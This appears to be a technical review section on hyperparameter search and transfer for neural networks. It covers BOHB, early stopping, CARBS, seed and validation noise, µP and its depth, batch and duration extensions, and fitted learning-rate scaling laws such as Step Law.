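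Hyperband still draws its configurations at random, and with large budgets its advantage over random search shrinks. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) replaces most of the random draws with proposals from a model similar to TPE. Short runs provide plenty of results, but these can be misleading, so BOHB fits its model to the longest training length that has at least d + 3 results, where d is the number of settings. With 14 settings it needs 17 results. After the bracket in the table, it would use the 27 results at 3 units and ignore the 81 at 1 unit, then move on to longer runs as their results accumulated.

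BOHB also draws a fixed share of configurations at random, which limits how much time it loses if short runs are useless. If a third of the draws were random and there were five brackets, it would take at most 3 × 5 = 15 times as long as random search. In practice, Falkner and colleagues found that it was often more than ten times as fast as ordinary Bayesian optimisation at finding good configurations.

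### When early rankings mislead

Early stopping works only if the ranking after a short run roughly predicts the final ranking. The learning rate often breaks this assumption. A high rate can keep the loss high until the schedule lowers the rate, so a search that compares runs halfway through may drop the best one. *Improving Multi-fidelity Optimization with a Recurring Learning Rate for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022) shows this late improvement in training runs of ResNet-56, an image classifier. It proposes compressing the whole learning-rate schedule into every round, so that the search compares short but complete runs. This method consistently beat successive halving and Hyperband in its experiments.

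Keeping more configurations also helps. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, recorded the training of models that predict clicks on advertisements and simulated thousands of searches on the records. Each search started with 256 configurations. When at least 32 survived to the end, the best one was among them in all 100 repetitions. The researchers had hoped to do better by predicting the rest of each learning curve, but their predictor needed complete curves to learn from, and using the same compute for extra survivors worked better.

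The share of runs to keep when stopping weaker ones early varies between projects. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, replayed ten sets of language-model pretraining runs from two projects and stopped the weaker runs after 20% of training. They wanted the best remaining run to finish within 1% of the best run in its set, measured as a share of the gap between the set's best and worst results. This meant keeping a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other.

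Early results can't reflect a change that hasn't happened yet. Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 models of 124 million parameters that differed, only after the 20% mark, in their code or in the length of the final learning-rate decline. The early leader finished ahead in 46% of the pairs that differed in code and 45% of those that differed in the decline, about the same as chance. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also received a description of each run, and both picked the winner in all 36 code-change pairs. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs, though, choosing by such forecasts was no better than keeping the current leaders.

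### Tuning services and cost-aware search

Some companies offer these methods as a service. A user of Google Vizier, for example, specifies a search space and a score, and the service proposes configurations. The user's machines train a model with each configuration and send back the results. Li and colleagues describe an early-stopping rule that Google's engineers published in 2017. The rule uses a Gaussian process to predict an unfinished trial's final performance by comparing its learning curve with those of earlier trials.

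The survey by Franceschi and colleagues discusses the practical problems of running trials in parallel. If a service hands out trials in batches, every machine has to wait for the slowest one. This wastes the most time when model size is one of the settings, because larger models take longer to train. Starting a new trial whenever a machine becomes free is much more efficient. For the exploratory stage of a project, Google's tuning playbook recommends quasi-random search over more advanced methods.

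Many researchers do little systematic search. Imbue's *Scaling Laws For Every Hyperparameter Via Cost-Aware HPO* cites an informal survey presented at a machine-learning conference in 2022. Nearly half of respondents tuned by hand, and at least two thirds used fewer than 25 trials.

Imbue, an AI company, developed a method called CARBS for searches in which some trials take far more compute than others. If model size is one of the settings, an ordinary search tends to favour large models however much compute they need. CARBS fits one Gaussian process to the score and another to the GPU-hours used, then looks for improvements close to the Pareto front of the two. Because it searches near configurations it has already tried, the user doesn't have to set limits on the search space. The results also show how the best value of each setting changes as the compute budget grows.

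In one search, CARBS tuned 19 settings over 340 training runs, on language models with 19 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Imbue used these runs to reproduce the Chinchilla result on how model size and training data should grow with compute. CARBS also tuned a simple reinforcement-learning method on ProcGen, a set of 16 game-like tasks. The tuned method matched the performance of the previously published settings with a quarter of the compute. Both results come from Imbue, which built CARBS, but the ProcGen result is fairly strong because the earlier researchers had also tuned their settings.

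### Lucky seeds and overused validation sets

When a search picks the best of many noisy scores, the winner's score is partly luck, whichever method proposed the configurations. Zhao and colleagues found that final losses had a standard deviation of 0.006 among runs that differed only in their random seed. If 100 equally good configurations had normally distributed noise of this size, the winner's loss would on average look about 0.015 (2.5 standard deviations) better than it really is. That is nearly four times the gap of 0.004 that Wen and colleagues measured between Muon and AdamW in long runs at 1.2 billion parameters, although the noise may be smaller in models of that size.

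The usual remedy is to train the best few configurations again with new seeds and ignore their original scores. This takes many runs when the differences are small. Measuring a difference of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.002 would take 18 runs of each configuration at this level of noise. It can make more sense to treat nearly equal scores as a tie and compare the configurations in other ways. In *Faynt* (2026), a project on models that play the video game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, successive halving on a model with 10 million parameters produced two finalists whose losses stayed within 0.0005 of each other for much of the final training. The researchers kept both, and one later turned out to be more stable.

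New seeds don't remove the luck that comes from the validation set, because every run is scored on the same examples. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 validation questions correctly, the random choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A larger validation set reduces this error. Cross-validation also reduces it by dividing the data into K parts, using each in turn for validation and averaging the scores, but this takes K times as many training runs. A surrogate model that allows for noise can also help, because it estimates a configuration's score partly from the scores of similar configurations, so a single lucky score counts for less. The final check on a separate test set is reliable only if nobody uses its result to choose different settings.

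### Why search stays on small models

Even with early stopping, a search takes more compute than a full training run of the model it tunes. In the example from Li and colleagues, each of the five rounds uses as much compute as one full run. For the 3.4-billion-parameter model that took 159 hours to train on eight GPUs, this five-round search would take 33 days on the same GPUs. Bayesian optimisation of 14 settings, with ten full trials per setting, would take two and a half years. A developer with the resources for only one run at the largest size can't search at that size.

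Search is still practical on small models, and it can correct settings that came from elsewhere. The *Faynt* team started from settings transferred from earlier experiments and tried 8 variations at 10 million parameters and 16 at 75 million. At 75 million, successive halving selected a Muon learning rate half the transferred value.

The best configuration for a small model may not be the best for a large one. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rankings of five random configurations on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.90, which for five items means that the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbours. However, five configurations are a small sample, and the learning rate was again a problem, because rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could look promising on the small model but lead to overfitting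 on the large one.

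## Rescaling a model so that small-scale settings carry over

Settings found on a small model help with a large one only if the best values stay the same as the model grows. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate changes. One solution is to rescale each layer's initial weights and learning rate as the model gets wider, so that the best base values stay nearly constant. Developers can then tune a small proxy model and copy its settings to the large target model without running any trials at full size. This is called hyperparameter transfer, and the best-known rules for it are the maximal update parametrisation, or µP.

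### Why the best learning rate moves with width

µP became a tuning method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues. They trained image classifiers with two hidden layers, at widths from 256 to 8,192, under the standard parametrisation. This draws each layer's initial weights with a variance of one over the number of inputs, and uses the same learning rate everywhere. The best learning rate fell roughly tenfold from the narrowest network to the widest. The narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest one, if training didn't diverge altogether.

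A tiny linear network shows the cause. It takes one number x, multiplies it by n input weights u, and combines the results with n output weights v:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x = (v·u) x

In the standard parametrisation, each u has variance 1 and each v has variance 1/n, so the output starts at a moderate size whatever the width. A gradient step with learning rate 1 replaces v with v + cu and u with u + cv, where c depends on the training example and doesn't grow with n. The output becomes

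f_new(x) = (v·u + c u·u + c v·v + c² u·v) x

The term u·u is the sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n, while v·v is about 1. With c = 0.1 and x = 1, one step changes the output by about 26 at width 256 and by about 819 at width 8,192.

No single learning rate suits both layers. Lowering it in proportion to width would keep the output stable, but the input weights would then hardly change, because the updates to u are proportional to the entries of v, which are already small in a wide network.

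µP gives them different ones. In this example it reduces the variance of v to 1/n², sets the learning rate for v to 1/n and raises the one for u to n. After one step,

f_new(x) = (v·u + (c/n) u·u + cn v·v + c² u·v) x

Both middle terms are now about c, so the output changes by about 0.2 at either width, and both layers learn.

### The rules for Adam

Those learning rates are for plain gradient descent. With Adam, every weight moves by about η per step however large its gradient is. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, and the updates tend to line up with those inputs, so one step can change the sum by about ηn. The learning rate of hidden layers therefore has to fall as 1/n. The embedding layer looks up a list of n numbers for each token and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate can stay the same.

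For a model that becomes four times as wide, say from 256 to 1,024, the rules are:

| Part of the model | Initial variance | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and biases | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden weight matrices | divided by 4 | divided by 4 |
| Output layer | divided by 16 | divided by 4 |

If the small model worked best with a learning rate of 0.004 in every layer, the wide model uses 0.001 in its hidden and output layers and 0.004 in its embedding. The standard parametrisation would divide the output variance by only 4 and leave every learning rate unchanged.

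µP also changes attention, the part of a transformer that compares pairs of tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers and adding up the products. The standard formula divides this sum by √d, which is right for unrelated lists. Training makes the lists correlated, so the sum grows like d, and µP divides by d.

It's easy to make mistakes when implementing these rules. *Tensor Programs V* recommends training models of several widths for a few steps and comparing the typical size of each layer's activations. If the activations grow or shrink with width, the code is wrong.

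Learning rate, momentum, initial scale and the shape of the schedule transferred. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and other settings that mainly prevent overfitting did not transfer even when the code was right, because their best values depend on the data as well as on the model's size.

### From 40 million parameters to GPT-3

In a fairly clean comparison from the 2022 experiments, the researchers tuned a translation model with 40 million parameters, spending the same compute on either five random trials of the full model or 64 trials of a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.00 for tuning the full model directly and 35.33 for transferring settings from the smaller one. Transfer was also more reliable, with a lower quartile of 35.27, against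 33.62 for direct tuning. When they copied the small model's settings without µP, training diverged.

The best-known result concerns the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The team reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left a proxy with about 40 million parameters, and ran a random search of 467 trials. Of these, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion, while the target would train on 300 billion. Taking compute as parameters times tokens, in billions, the search used

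0.04 × (4 × 350 + 16 × 117) / (6.7 × 300) ≈ 0.07

or 7% of the compute of the final run.

The first attempts to train the full model diverged, as did 101 of the proxy runs. The team traced those failures to 16-bit arithmetic, which rounded very small numbers in the gradient calculation down to zero, and finished the run in 32-bit arithmetic. The resulting model beat most of the published scores for GPT-3 6.7B and roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter version. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 72.0%, against 67.4% for GPT-3 6.7B.

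It is unclear how much of this gain came from the transferred settings. The new model also had a different form of attention, a different schedule and higher numerical precision. The team retrained the old model as a control, but later found that it had used the older attention by mistake. The published settings may also have been easy to improve on, since Wen and colleagues later found that GPT-3's learning rate for small models was far too low. Still, the experiment showed that settings tuned on a small model could produce a competitive model with 168 times as many parameters.

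Many developers have since adopted µP or something like it. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) mentions MetaP, an internal technique Meta used for Llama 4, and configuration files that suggest xAI used µP for Grok-2. Adoption is only weak evidence that the transferred settings were close to the best ones, because hardly anyone has the compute to check by running a search on models that large.

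### Depth, batch size and duration

µP's theory covers only width, but developers also make large models deeper and train them for longer with bigger batches. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper network makes more additions. *Don't be lazy*, a 2025 paper by Dey and colleagues, introduced CompleteP, which shrinks each addition as the number of layers grows. Apple researchers extended it to batch size and duration and called the result Complete(d)P. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*.

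For a network m times as deep, Complete(d)P multiplies each layer's contribution by m^(−p), with p between ½ and 1. At p = 1, doubling the depth halves each contribution. Dey and colleagues had found that transfer got worse at p = ½, but the Apple team found that it worked at both p = ½ and p = 1.

Settings can transfer poorly to deeper models when the scaling rules leave out depth. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that settings from a 12-layer vision model transferred well to wider models of the same depth under µP, but a much deeper model underfitted. The 12-layer model had also been trained on a different set of images, but this was true of the successful transfers too.

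The rules for batch size and duration treat training as a random walk, in which every step mixes a useful direction with noise from the choice of batch. Larger batches have less noise. The aim is to keep the walk statistically similar when the batch size changes. If the batch becomes b times as large and the total amount of data D times as large, then

- the learning rate and weight decay change by a factor of √(b/D)
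- AdamW's 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ change by a factor of b/D

With four times the data and the same batch size, for example, the learning rate and weight decay halve, and β₁ goes from 0.9 to 0.975. With four times the batch size and the same data, the learning rate doubles. If both grow fourfold, the number of steps stays the same and so do the settings. The Apple team expects this scaling to break down for very large batches, where each step is too coarse to approximate a smooth random walk.

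Studies disagree on the exponent for duration. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also finds that longer runs need lower peak learning rates, but it divides the rate by the cube root of the increase in duration, while Complete(d)P divides it by the square root. For a run 64 times as long, that means dividing by 4 rather than 8. The newer experiments used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, so the right exponent may depend on the architecture.

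The shape of the learning-rate schedule matters too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules on a 121-million-parameter model, and the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best one for a longer run. They used a single cosine schedule for their transfer experiments, so their duration rule might change if the schedule could also vary with duration.

### Tuning each part of the network separately

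µP already gives different layers different learning rates, so there is no obvious reason for the best base values to be equal. The Apple team therefore tuned them separately, on a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens. They tuned 79 settings in total, giving each of 13 types of module, such as the embedding or the attention weights, its own learning rate, weight decay, initial scale and other AdamW settings, and adjusting the contributions of layers at different depths.

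Random search works badly here because the learning rate at which training becomes unstable differs between modules by orders of magnitude, and the boundary of the stable region has a complicated shape. With wide search ranges, almost every trial fails, while narrow ranges may exclude the best values. Standard Bayesian optimisation also worked poorly. The team instead searched near the best configuration found so far. Each trial multiplied every setting by a random factor between ½ and 2, and the range shrank whenever 100 trials brought no improvement. The search used 5,000 trials and 6,730 GPU-hours, although the first 3,168 GPU-hours gave 99% of the gain.

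At 50 million parameters, a model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the one with separate settings. The team then transferred both sets of settings to larger models without retuning. For the largest, with 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion training tokens, the paper reports a 1.32-fold speed-up. It also reports that compute increased about 600 times, but this figure is hard to interpret. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives an increase of about 13,000 times for the 7.2-billion-parameter run and 420 times for another run with 1.3 billion parameters.

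The speed-up seems to shrink slowly as models grow, and the team doesn't know whether the transfer is imperfect or large models benefit less from separate settings. A larger proxy might help. In a test with a single learning rate, tuning on a 58-million-parameter proxy slightly worsened a 483-million-parameter model, while tuning on a 136-million-parameter proxy did almost no harm.

The search makes most sense for developers who train larger models or reuse the settings. Estimated as parameters times tokens, the compute for all 5,000 trials is 39% of that for the 7.2-billion-parameter run, which is more than a 1.32-fold speed-up would save. Stopping the search at 3,168 GPU-hours would reduce the share to about 18%.

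### Disagreement about why µP works

µP's derivation assumes a fixed number of training steps while the width goes to infinity. Real training is closer to the opposite, with many steps and moderate width. The derivation also assumes that updates stay closely aligned with a layer's inputs. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment while training language models and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start.

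Their argument starts from relative changes. The fraction by which a layer's output changes in one step is

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

where the alignment ratio compares how strongly the update and the existing weights line up with the inputs. At the start, the weights are random and the ratio grows with the square root of width. A network four times as wide then needs relative weight changes half as large, which is what µP's lower learning rate provides. But the measured ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks need relative weight changes of the same size.

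Weight decay can keep the relative weight change per step the same across network widths. AdamW's updates make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. At that point the relative change per step is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. If a developer widens the network fourfold, divides η by 4 and leaves λ unchanged, the relative change halves and stays too small. If the developer also multiplies λ by 4, ηλ stays constant and the relative change is the same at both widths. This is called independent weight decay, and in a test on models of up to 1 billion parameters, learning rates transferred well only with it.

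On this account, weight decay eventually cancels µP's reduction of the learning rate, so the reduction matters mainly early in training, when it acts like a longer warm-up. Kosson and colleagues found that a stronger explicit warm-up could largely replace µP's scaling.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, give a different explanation. They compared µP with a standard parametrisation in which every learning rate falls in inverse proportion to width. The two then differ in the learning rate of the embedding, the learning rate of the normalisation layers, the initial variance of the output layer and the scaling of attention. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of these four differences at widths from 128 to 2,048.

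The embedding's learning rate accounted for most of the difference between the standard parametrisation and µP. The standard parametrisation transferred about as well as µP once the researchers stopped reducing that rate with width, and training in µP became unstable when they did reduce it. Slowing the embedding early in a run did more lasting damage than slowing it later. It is still unexplained why a layer that learns too slowly should destabilise the rest. *Tensor Programs V* had described part of the problem in 2022, noting that a single learning rate low enough to keep a wide model's outputs stable leaves its word embeddings almost untrained.

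The two explanations are partly compatible. Kalra and Barkeshli compared two parametrisations that both keep ηλ constant as width changes, as Kosson and colleagues recommend, so the ablations show what else matters once weight decay is scaled that way. Kalra and Barkeshli also found reliable transfer in some models trained without weight decay, so weight decay can't be strictly necessary. Kosson and colleagues' explanation is that without decay the weights keep growing, and their relative changes eventually stop depending on the learning rate. But Kalra and Barkeshli also found that weight decay couldn't fix the most unstable parametrisations, which supports their view that the embedding has to learn fast enough. They trained each configuration with only one random seed, on one dataset and at no more than about 1 billion parameters.

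### The robustness exponent

Even a good parametrisation leaves a small error in the transferred learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli wanted to know whether this error becomes more or less harmful as models grow, and fitted three formulas to their results. With r for the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate and n for width, they are:

- lowest achievable loss: L*(n) = L∞ + A n^(−α)
- best learning rate: r*(n) = r∞ + B n^(−β)
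- curvature of the loss around the best learning rate: H(n) = C n^γ

A model whose learning rate is off by Δr loses about ½ H(n) (Δr)². Suppose the error is about as large as the distance the best rate still has to move, B n^(−β). The loss from the error is then proportional to n^(γ − 2β). Dividing by A n^(−α), the part of the loss that extra width can still remove, gives a ratio proportional to n^κ, where

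κ = α − 2β + γ

If κ is negative, the error matters less as the model widens. For example, with α = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, κ is −0.6, and a model 16 times as wide has a relative penalty 0.19 times as large. If β is 0.1 instead, the best rate settles more slowly, κ is +0.2, and the penalty grows by a factor of 1.7.

The exponent assumes that the error in the chosen learning rate shrinks as the best rate converges. If a developer's choice is always off by a factor of two, the relative penalty instead changes as n^(α + γ), which grows with width in this example. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that proving the best learning rate converges, as Hayou did in 2026 for deep linear networks under µP, doesn't prove that it converges fast enough to be useful.

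For µP without weight decay, κ was −2.64, though its sign is more informative than its exact value because the researchers capped their fitted exponents at 2. The standard parametrisation also had a clearly negative κ, but its results were noisier, and the fitted formulas predicted its losses with about three times the error they had for µP. Changing only the attention scaling, in either parametrisation, made κ strongly positive, so adopting only some of µP's rules can make transfer worse.

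κ also rose towards zero when the researchers used weight decay and increased the data along with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter. The number of training steps then grows roughly as n², and keeping ηλ constant may no longer be right. Qiu and colleagues found that reducing the product as 1/n was nearly optimal in this setting. Kalra and Barkeshli tried 1/n², which earlier work by Bergsma and colleagues implies. The best learning rate moved less, but the shape of the loss curve still changed with width. For a model four times as wide, the three rules leave ηλ unchanged, divide it by 4 or divide it by 16.

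### Large models are less sensitive

Transfer may also work because large models tolerate more error in their settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran random searches on language models of different sizes and measured the share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, random search needs 37 trials on the small model and 10 on the larger one for a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration.

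They also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near the optimum. This number fell to about one as models grew, which could explain why several transfer methods work reasonably well.

It also means that the proxy needs a more thorough search than its size suggests. With only 4 or 16 configurations per model size, Lourie and colleagues couldn't recover the usual relationship between model size and loss. They needed 256 for an accurate fit. Fortunately, their smallest models train in less than an hour on one GPU.

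But 0.1 bits per character is a wide margin. At roughly four characters per token, it equals about 0.28 in the per-token loss that most language-model papers report, far more than the gap between Muon and AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. A poor setting can also still ruin a larger model's training, as a learning rate of 0.008 did to AdamW's run at that size. And the searches stopped at 268 million parameters and did not use µP. Lourie and colleagues say that using it might change the pattern.

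### Muon, Shampoo and training after pretraining

Each optimiser needs its own version of µP, because the size of its updates depends on width in its own way. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for several matrix-based optimisers from one condition, that each step should change a layer's output by an amount that doesn't depend on width. For Muon, the learning rate should be proportional to

√(number of outputs / number of inputs)

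Under Muon, a hidden matrix with equally many inputs and outputs can therefore keep its learning rate as the model widens, whereas under AdamW the rate would fall as 1/n. The same holds for the basic form of Shampoo. But small changes to the optimiser change the rule. For the Muon-Kimi variant, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) divides the hidden learning rate by the square root of the increase in width, so a fourfold widening halves it. Some earlier large-scale work on Muon used Adam's rule, which Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect.

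Even with the right rules, the best learning rate for some of these optimisers still drifted at realistic widths. Two changes mostly fixed this. One splits each weight matrix into fixed-size blocks and transforms each block separately. The other, spectral normalisation, rescales each update to set the maximum factor by which it can stretch any input. The steady 1.4-fold advantage over AdamW that Qiu and colleagues reported depends on getting these details right.

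µP is also much less help once pretraining is over, since the weights a developer starts from are no longer random numbers that can be rescaled freely. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examines direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a finished language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across five Qwen3 models, the estimated best learning rate rose from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and then fell up to 14 billion. Reusing settings from one preference dataset on another cost nothing at 0.6 billion parameters but was increasingly harmful in larger models, the reverse of the fading sensitivity in pretraining. When the best value moves like this, a developer can try to predict its path with a fitted formula, an approach that *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) tests directly against µP transfer.

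## Predicting the best settings from fitted formulas

µP rescales a model so that its best learning rate stays nearly constant. The alternative is to leave the model as it is, let the best learning rate change, and predict the new value. A hyperparameter scaling law is a formula for such predictions, fitted to small runs. It can also cover the amount of training data and the batch size.

### Fitting a formula to small runs

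The usual formula is a power law,

η*(N, D) = c · N^α · D^β

where η* is the best peak learning rate, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Finding the constants c, α and β takes three steps:

1. Train small models of several sizes on several amounts of data, trying a range of learning rates for each combination.
2. For each combination of N and D, fit a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of the learning rate. Its lowest point gives η*.
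3. Take logarithms of the power law, which gives log η* = log c + α log N + β log D, and find the constants by linear regression.

The parabola can place the minimum between the tested values. Suppose learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 give losses of 2.52, 2.50 and 2.51. The parabola through these points is lowest at about 0.00112. But this estimate is sensitive to noise. The standard deviation between seeds in Zhao and colleagues' runs was 0.006, and changing the last loss alone by that much would move the estimate to 0.00104 or 0.00126.

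The biggest study of this kind is by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*. They trained about 3,700 language models, using nearly a million GPU-hours, and varied learning rate and batch size together. Their two formulas, known as Step Law, are

η* = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

B* = 0.58 · D^0.571

where N leaves out the embedding parameters and B* is the best batch size in tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Step Law predicts a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues kept this combination out of the fit and trained 120 models there to find the true optimum. Step Law's prediction came within 0.09% of the lowest loss, while earlier formulas from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek missed it by more than 0.9%. If loss falls with compute to the power 0.05, the first gap is worth about 2% of the compute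 and the second nearly 19%.

The test somewhat favoured Step Law, because the test runs always lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁵, whatever its peak, while most of the earlier formulas came from runs that ended at a tenth of the peak. Li and colleagues found that this more common practice makes lower peaks look best. But Step Law also worked well on data it wasn't fitted to. When the researchers raised the share of code in the training data to 57%, the settings it predicted gave a loss within 0.25% of the lowest.

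### Outside the fitted range

A power law can fail outside the range of the runs behind it. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested Step Law on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, far below the 60 million where its data begin. A power law still fitted well, but with different constants:

η* = 0.0985 · N^(−0.508) · D^0.238

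B* = 0.00036 · D^0.931

Step Law's learning rates were typically four times too high. For 1 million parameters and 20 million tokens, it gives 0.016, while the new formula gives 0.005. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the training data also differed. Romanyukov and colleagues used simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, while Li and colleagues used web text, mathematics and code with a vocabulary of 65,536.

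Errors also occur when predicting settings for larger models. In the blog series *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lucas Lingle fitted a formula whose predicted learning rate was off by a factor of four at 4.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Interpolating between the tested values with a smooth curve improved the prediction. Lingle's exponent on data also differed from Step Law's, and Lingle suspected that the tested learning rates were too far apart.

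### Why the formulas disagree about data

In January 2026, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a formula in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*:

η* = 38.4588 · N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509)

The best learning rate falls with more data here, whereas in Step Law it rises. An earlier study, *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024), also found that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, with an exponent of −0.32.

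Part of the disagreement probably comes from the batch size, since larger batches allow higher learning rates. Step Law's batch size grows with the data, whereas the Shanghai team kept it at 4 million tokens. Complete(d)P's rule that the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size gives a rough correction. If the batch size grows as D^0.571, it contributes 0.571 / 2 ≈ 0.29 to the learning rate's exponent on D. Subtracting 0.29 from that exponent gives an estimate for a fixed batch size.

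| Formula | Schedule | Batch size | Exponent on D | Estimate for a fixed batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law | cosine decline to 10⁻⁵ | grows as D^0.571 | +0.31 | +0.02 |
| Romanyukov and colleagues | cosine decline to 10⁻⁵ | grows as D^0.931 | +0.24 | −0.23 |
| Shanghai formula | constant after warm-up | fixed | −0.35 | −0.35 |

On this estimate, the batch size explains a little under half of the gap between Step Law and the Shanghai formula. The schedule may explain some of the rest. A learning rate that never declines keeps adding noise to the weights until the end, so a long run benefits from a lower rate. A cosine schedule removes much of that noise as the rate falls. But the schedule can't be the whole explanation, since the study that found −0.32 also used a cosine schedule. None of these studies varied the schedule and the treatment of batch size separately, so it's hard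 to tell how much of the gap each explains.

Weight decay adds to the uncertainty. Both teams fixed it at 0.1, so their best learning rates may partly compensate for a weight decay that doesn't suit the length of the run. *Power Lines* (2025) gives a way to predict it from the quantity

τ = B / (ηλD)

AdamW's weights mostly reflect the last 1/(ηλ) steps, and a run has D/B steps, so τ is the share of the run that the weights mostly reflect. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, τ is 0.1. The best τ follows a power law in the number of tokens per parameter. A developer who has fitted that law can use it to find the best τ, then calculate the weight decay as λ = B / (ηDτ). Doubling the batch size with everything else unchanged therefore doubles the best weight decay.

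### A worked prediction

The paper doesn't state the units for the Shanghai formula. Its appendix lists the best learning rates at 120 billion tokens, including 0.000555 for a model with 4 billion parameters. Putting raw counts of parameters and tokens into the formula gives a value about 15 times too low. The formula matches the list to within 7% if N and D are in billions, N includes all parameters, and the result is in units of 10⁻⁴.

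For 12 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, it then gives

38.4588 × 12^(−0.2219) × 500^(−0.3509) ≈ 38.4588 × 0.576 × 0.113 ≈ 2.5

or a learning rate of 0.00025. Step Law gives 0.00046 for the same model, with a batch of 2.8 million tokens. These are less than a factor of two apart, but with ten times as much data the Shanghai formula gives 0.00011 and Step Law 0.00092, a factor of eight. A developer should therefore choose the formula whose schedule and treatment of batch size match the planned run, and be careful about predictions for much more data than the fit covered.

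### Fitting against µP transfer

The Shanghai team fitted its formula on mixture-of-experts models so that it could compare the formula with µTransfer (hyperparameter transfer under µP).

For the fitted formula, the team trained four sizes of model, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, in 26 runs of about 120 billion tokens each. The constant learning rate saved a lot of computation. A model saved after 80 billion tokens is the same as the result of an 80-billion-token run, so a single run provides data for many values of D. (With a cosine schedule, each length needs its own run.) The team also extended each loss curve to 220 billion tokens using the fitted formula

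L(D) = L₀ + A · D^(−γ)

and then estimated the best learning rate at intervals of 10 billion tokens. Some of the evidence for the exponent on D therefore comes from predicted losses. The predictions were poor for the lowest learning rate but good for higher ones. In a later check on a model with 4 billion parameters, the curve predicted a loss of 2.066 at 500 billion tokens, and the actual loss was 2.070.

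For µTransfer, the team searched over the learning rate and the size of the initial weights on 2-billion-parameter proxy models trained for about 200 billion tokens. It then rescaled both for the target models, using µP's rules and Complete(d)P's extensions to depth and training duration.

The two targets had 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, of which 530 million and 1.3 billion were active for each token. Each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted learning rate gave better scores at both sizes on MMLU and CMMLU, multiple-choice tests of knowledge in English and Chinese. The team then trained the smaller target on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data while lowering the learning rate, and the advantage remained:

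| Test, 4-billion-parameter model | µTransfer | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.23% | 43.51% |
| CMMLU | 40.58% | 42.81% |

The team attributes this to newer architectures needing µP less. Its models used QK-Norm, which normalises the lists of numbers that attention compares. With QK-Norm, the internal values of ordinary models didn't grow out of control as width increased, but the instability returned when the team removed QK-Norm.

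The team also searched for separate learning rates for four parts of the network and found almost no gain. At 4 billion parameters, the best rate for the embedding was nearly four times that for the output layer, which agrees with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that embeddings need a high learning rate. Using these separate rates changed the loss by at most 0.01, though at a loss of about 2.1 that could be worth up to 10% of the compute.

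This is limited evidence against µP, because the paper reports only one run per method at each target size, and a gap of one or two points between single runs could be partly luck. The two methods also differed in learning rate, initial weights, weight decay and the scaling of deeper layers, so we can't tell which part of µTransfer made it do worse. The width rule is unlikely to be the cause, since the targets were only 1.5 and 2 times as wide as their proxies. The duration rule is a more plausible cause, since it multiplies the learning rate by 0.63 when training grows from 200 to 500 billion tokens, while the fitted formula multiplies it by 0.73. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the duration rule with cosine schedules, not constant learning rates.

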